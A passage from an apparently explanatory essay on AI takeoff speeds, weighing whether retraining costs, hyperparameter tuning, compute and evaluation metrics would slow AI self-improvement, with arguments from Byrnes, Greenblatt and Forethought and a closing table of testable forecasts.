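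His claim about narrow goals has the best support. Agents in PostTrainBench did best relative to human developers when training a model for one narrow, easily checked skill. The limit on parallel agents is less certain because it assumes a person has to assign the work. An AI that could plan research would not need someone to think of 300 tasks, but it would still need the computing power to run them.

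METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic fits poorly with a linear trend. Lambert could reply that a one-time boost from better tools also looks like an acceleration at first. Another year or two of data could show whether the rate of progress keeps rising or settles at a higher level.

### The time it takes to train each successor

People who expect slow progress throughout often argue from how deep learning works. A language model's abilities depend on billions of trained parameters, and nobody knows how to improve those by reading them. To improve on itself, the model mostly has to train a successor, rather than find flaws in its own source code and rewrite it, as in older accounts of self-improvement. Training a successor can cost tens of millions to billions of dollars, and equal gains in ability tend to require ever larger increases in compute. One critic who made this case in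 a forum debate expected AI to take years, and possibly decades, to go from human level to far beyond it.

Tuning makes this problem worse. A commenter in the same debate estimated that finding a good AGI design would take several thousand training runs at more than $2 million each. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost more than $6 billion, so each round of self-improvement would be a major investment.

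Others replied that an AI can improve without retraining, by writing better tools and instructions for itself, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. An AI could also improve its successor's training code, which is ordinary software.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow progress once AI had automated all AI research. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because developers have to use one doubling to shorten training runs instead of improving models. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

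Retraining delays takeoff much more if full automation arrives suddenly, because developers have no time to shorten their training runs in advance. In a simple simulation where software efficiency at first doubles about once a month, progress becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining, 10 months with a 30-day training run and 16 months with a 100-day run. In reality, progress would reach some limit instead of becoming infinite.

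A bottleneck at tuning would make sudden automation more likely, but retraining slows progress most when automation is sudden. This weakens the forecast of a late start followed by a jump. The delay from retraining would be longer if people had to tune every successor. Forethought calls the work on retraining a rough research note.

The history of AI training gives another reason to doubt that AI would progress quickly on fixed hardware. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from this period in small experiments and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. It estimates that other innovations in the literature add less than another factor of ten.

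Some improvements help more as compute grows, so an AI without additional hardware might get much less out of them. Small proxy runs would also tend to understate their benefit, which would make tuning harder. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that this pattern can support arguments for or against a software-driven acceleration, depending on the other assumptions.

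### Byrnes's rate-limiter argument

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a sharp takeoff for reasons that have little to do with self-improvement. He predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually discover a very different learning algorithm, more like the brain's. Once this new kind of AI does anything clearly relevant to AGI, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to become superintelligent. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks AI could help with the last part of the work, but that this would only shorten an already short period.

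Byrnes challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name what would slow it down. They often say that if an ingredient, such as more speed or more copies, gives an easy and large gain, developers will have used it before AI reaches human level. Byrnes answers that this can't be true of every ingredient. He argues that something has to limit the rate of progress, allowing AI to do impressive work but still holding it back from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of effort. He says he can't see what that could be.

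Byrnes's main reason is that the systems learn differently. Language models quickly reach a useful level by imitating human text, while the new kind of AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. Anything that could keep it from superintelligence would therefore also keep it from doing useful work. Byrnes adds that if developers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

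In the comments, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the need for compute would limit the pace of progress. He expects the first working versions to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Developers would run them on large clusters and combine them with language models, and efficiency would then improve over years. As evidence, he estimated that AlphaZero's method would take 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one, a gap of 5.5 standard deviations among Go players. He expects slower gains in general AI, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. If that rate held across the same gap, closing it would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

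Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. An AI with only some of them could be impressive but limited, and finding the rest could take a long time. Byrnes replied that an AI without the essential parts would do only what language models can already do, so it would not count as impressive.

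Both replies show that a smooth takeoff is possible in a new paradigm, but not that it is likely, since nobody has built the kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind. His own argument depends heavily on the belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core.

### Whether tuning could be the rate-limiter

Numerical settings are unlikely to be a bottleneck that delays takeoff and then makes it sharper. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes says that developers have always used close to the best hyperparameters for language models, except that until 2022 they followed a scaling rule that made their models too large for the amount of training data. Developers still built impressive systems during this period, including OpenAI's GPT-3. Correcting the error didn't take hundreds of person-years or make language models superintelligent.

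Byrnes thinks the mistake persisted partly because it mattered little in smaller runs, and partly because finding it took a series of very large runs. This fits the weak form of the argument about tuning. He says he has no experience training language models. "Approximately the best" is probably too generous. For example, retuning with μP seemed to help GPT-3 about as much as doubling its size. Still, that gain is much too small to make the difference between an impressive AI and a superintelligent one.

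Seriously bad numerical settings also tend to show themselves quickly, whereas a rate-limiter would have to cause a large deficit that lasts for years.

Structural choices are more likely to cause a delay, especially in a new paradigm where developers have no tested rules to copy. Byrnes expects neuroscience to supply much of the structure that a slow search could not find. If it doesn't, developers may need many trials, and the length of the delay would depend on how much compute each trial takes.

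*Foom & Doom 1* assumes that training takes about two weeks on roughly ten H100 processors. A hundred trials would then take two weeks on 1,000 processors, or 20 weeks on 100 processors if developers ran ten at a time and learned from each batch. In that case, tuning would hardly slow takeoff. If Greenblatt is right that early versions need 1,000 times as much compute, each trial would occupy 10,000 processors for two weeks, and a developer with one such cluster would need almost four years for the same hundred trials. Tuning could then seriously slow takeoff, but more computing power would remove the bottleneck.

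The choice of metric fits Byrnes's description best. An AI trained on answers that a program can check may be excellent at mathematics but much worse at choosing research problems, for which nobody has a reliable score. A system with this limit could do impressive work and still be far from superintelligent. Nobody knows how long removing the limit would take. Byrnes would reply that humans don't need a new score for each profession, because one brain design can learn them all. Someone would still have to choose what drives learning in an AI with such a design, but perhaps only once.

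Tuning could also slow progress through many small problems instead of one large one. Byrnes mentions the idea of 10,000 separate limiters in a footnote but rejects it because he expects intelligence to have a simple core. The history of language models partly supports his view. He estimates that, apart from the switch to the transformer architecture, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to about a factor of ten.

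However, a rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a larger share of progress to data. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. Karpathy's nanochat now reaches a similar level for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this might be the product of a 6x gain from hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from technical optimization and 8x from data. Selecting good data takes many separate decisions, which could keep progress gradual. Byrnes expects his new paradigm to depend much less on training data, so this limit might not apply to it.

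### Predictions that researchers can check

| Forecast | What it predicts | What the evidence shows so far |
|---|---|---|
| Late start, then a jump | AI adds little to AI research before AGI, and progress then accelerates suddenly | METR attributes faster progress at Anthropic mostly to AI, which counts against the late start. Nobody can check the jump yet |
| Gradual automation | AI takes over research tasks one at a time, and progress speeds up over years | Agents already do much of the engineering while people set priorities, as predicted. Whether the last step to be automated makes a small difference is unknown |
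| Lossy self-improvement | AI takes over hyperparameters, but friction keeps progress roughly linear | Agents match good search algorithms at numerical tuning. The recent acceleration fits poorly, but it may be a single boost |
| Slow throughout | The length and price of training runs limit the pace of improvement | METR found faster progress that growth in training compute does not explain, which counts against a strict version. Developers could test the rest by tracking how long their training runs take |
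| New paradigm (Byrnes) | A little-known kind of AI becomes superintelligent within about two years of first looking relevant, using little compute | Nobody can check this before such an AI exists. A related prediction is open to testing now: that language models will never found and run a billion-dollar company without human help |
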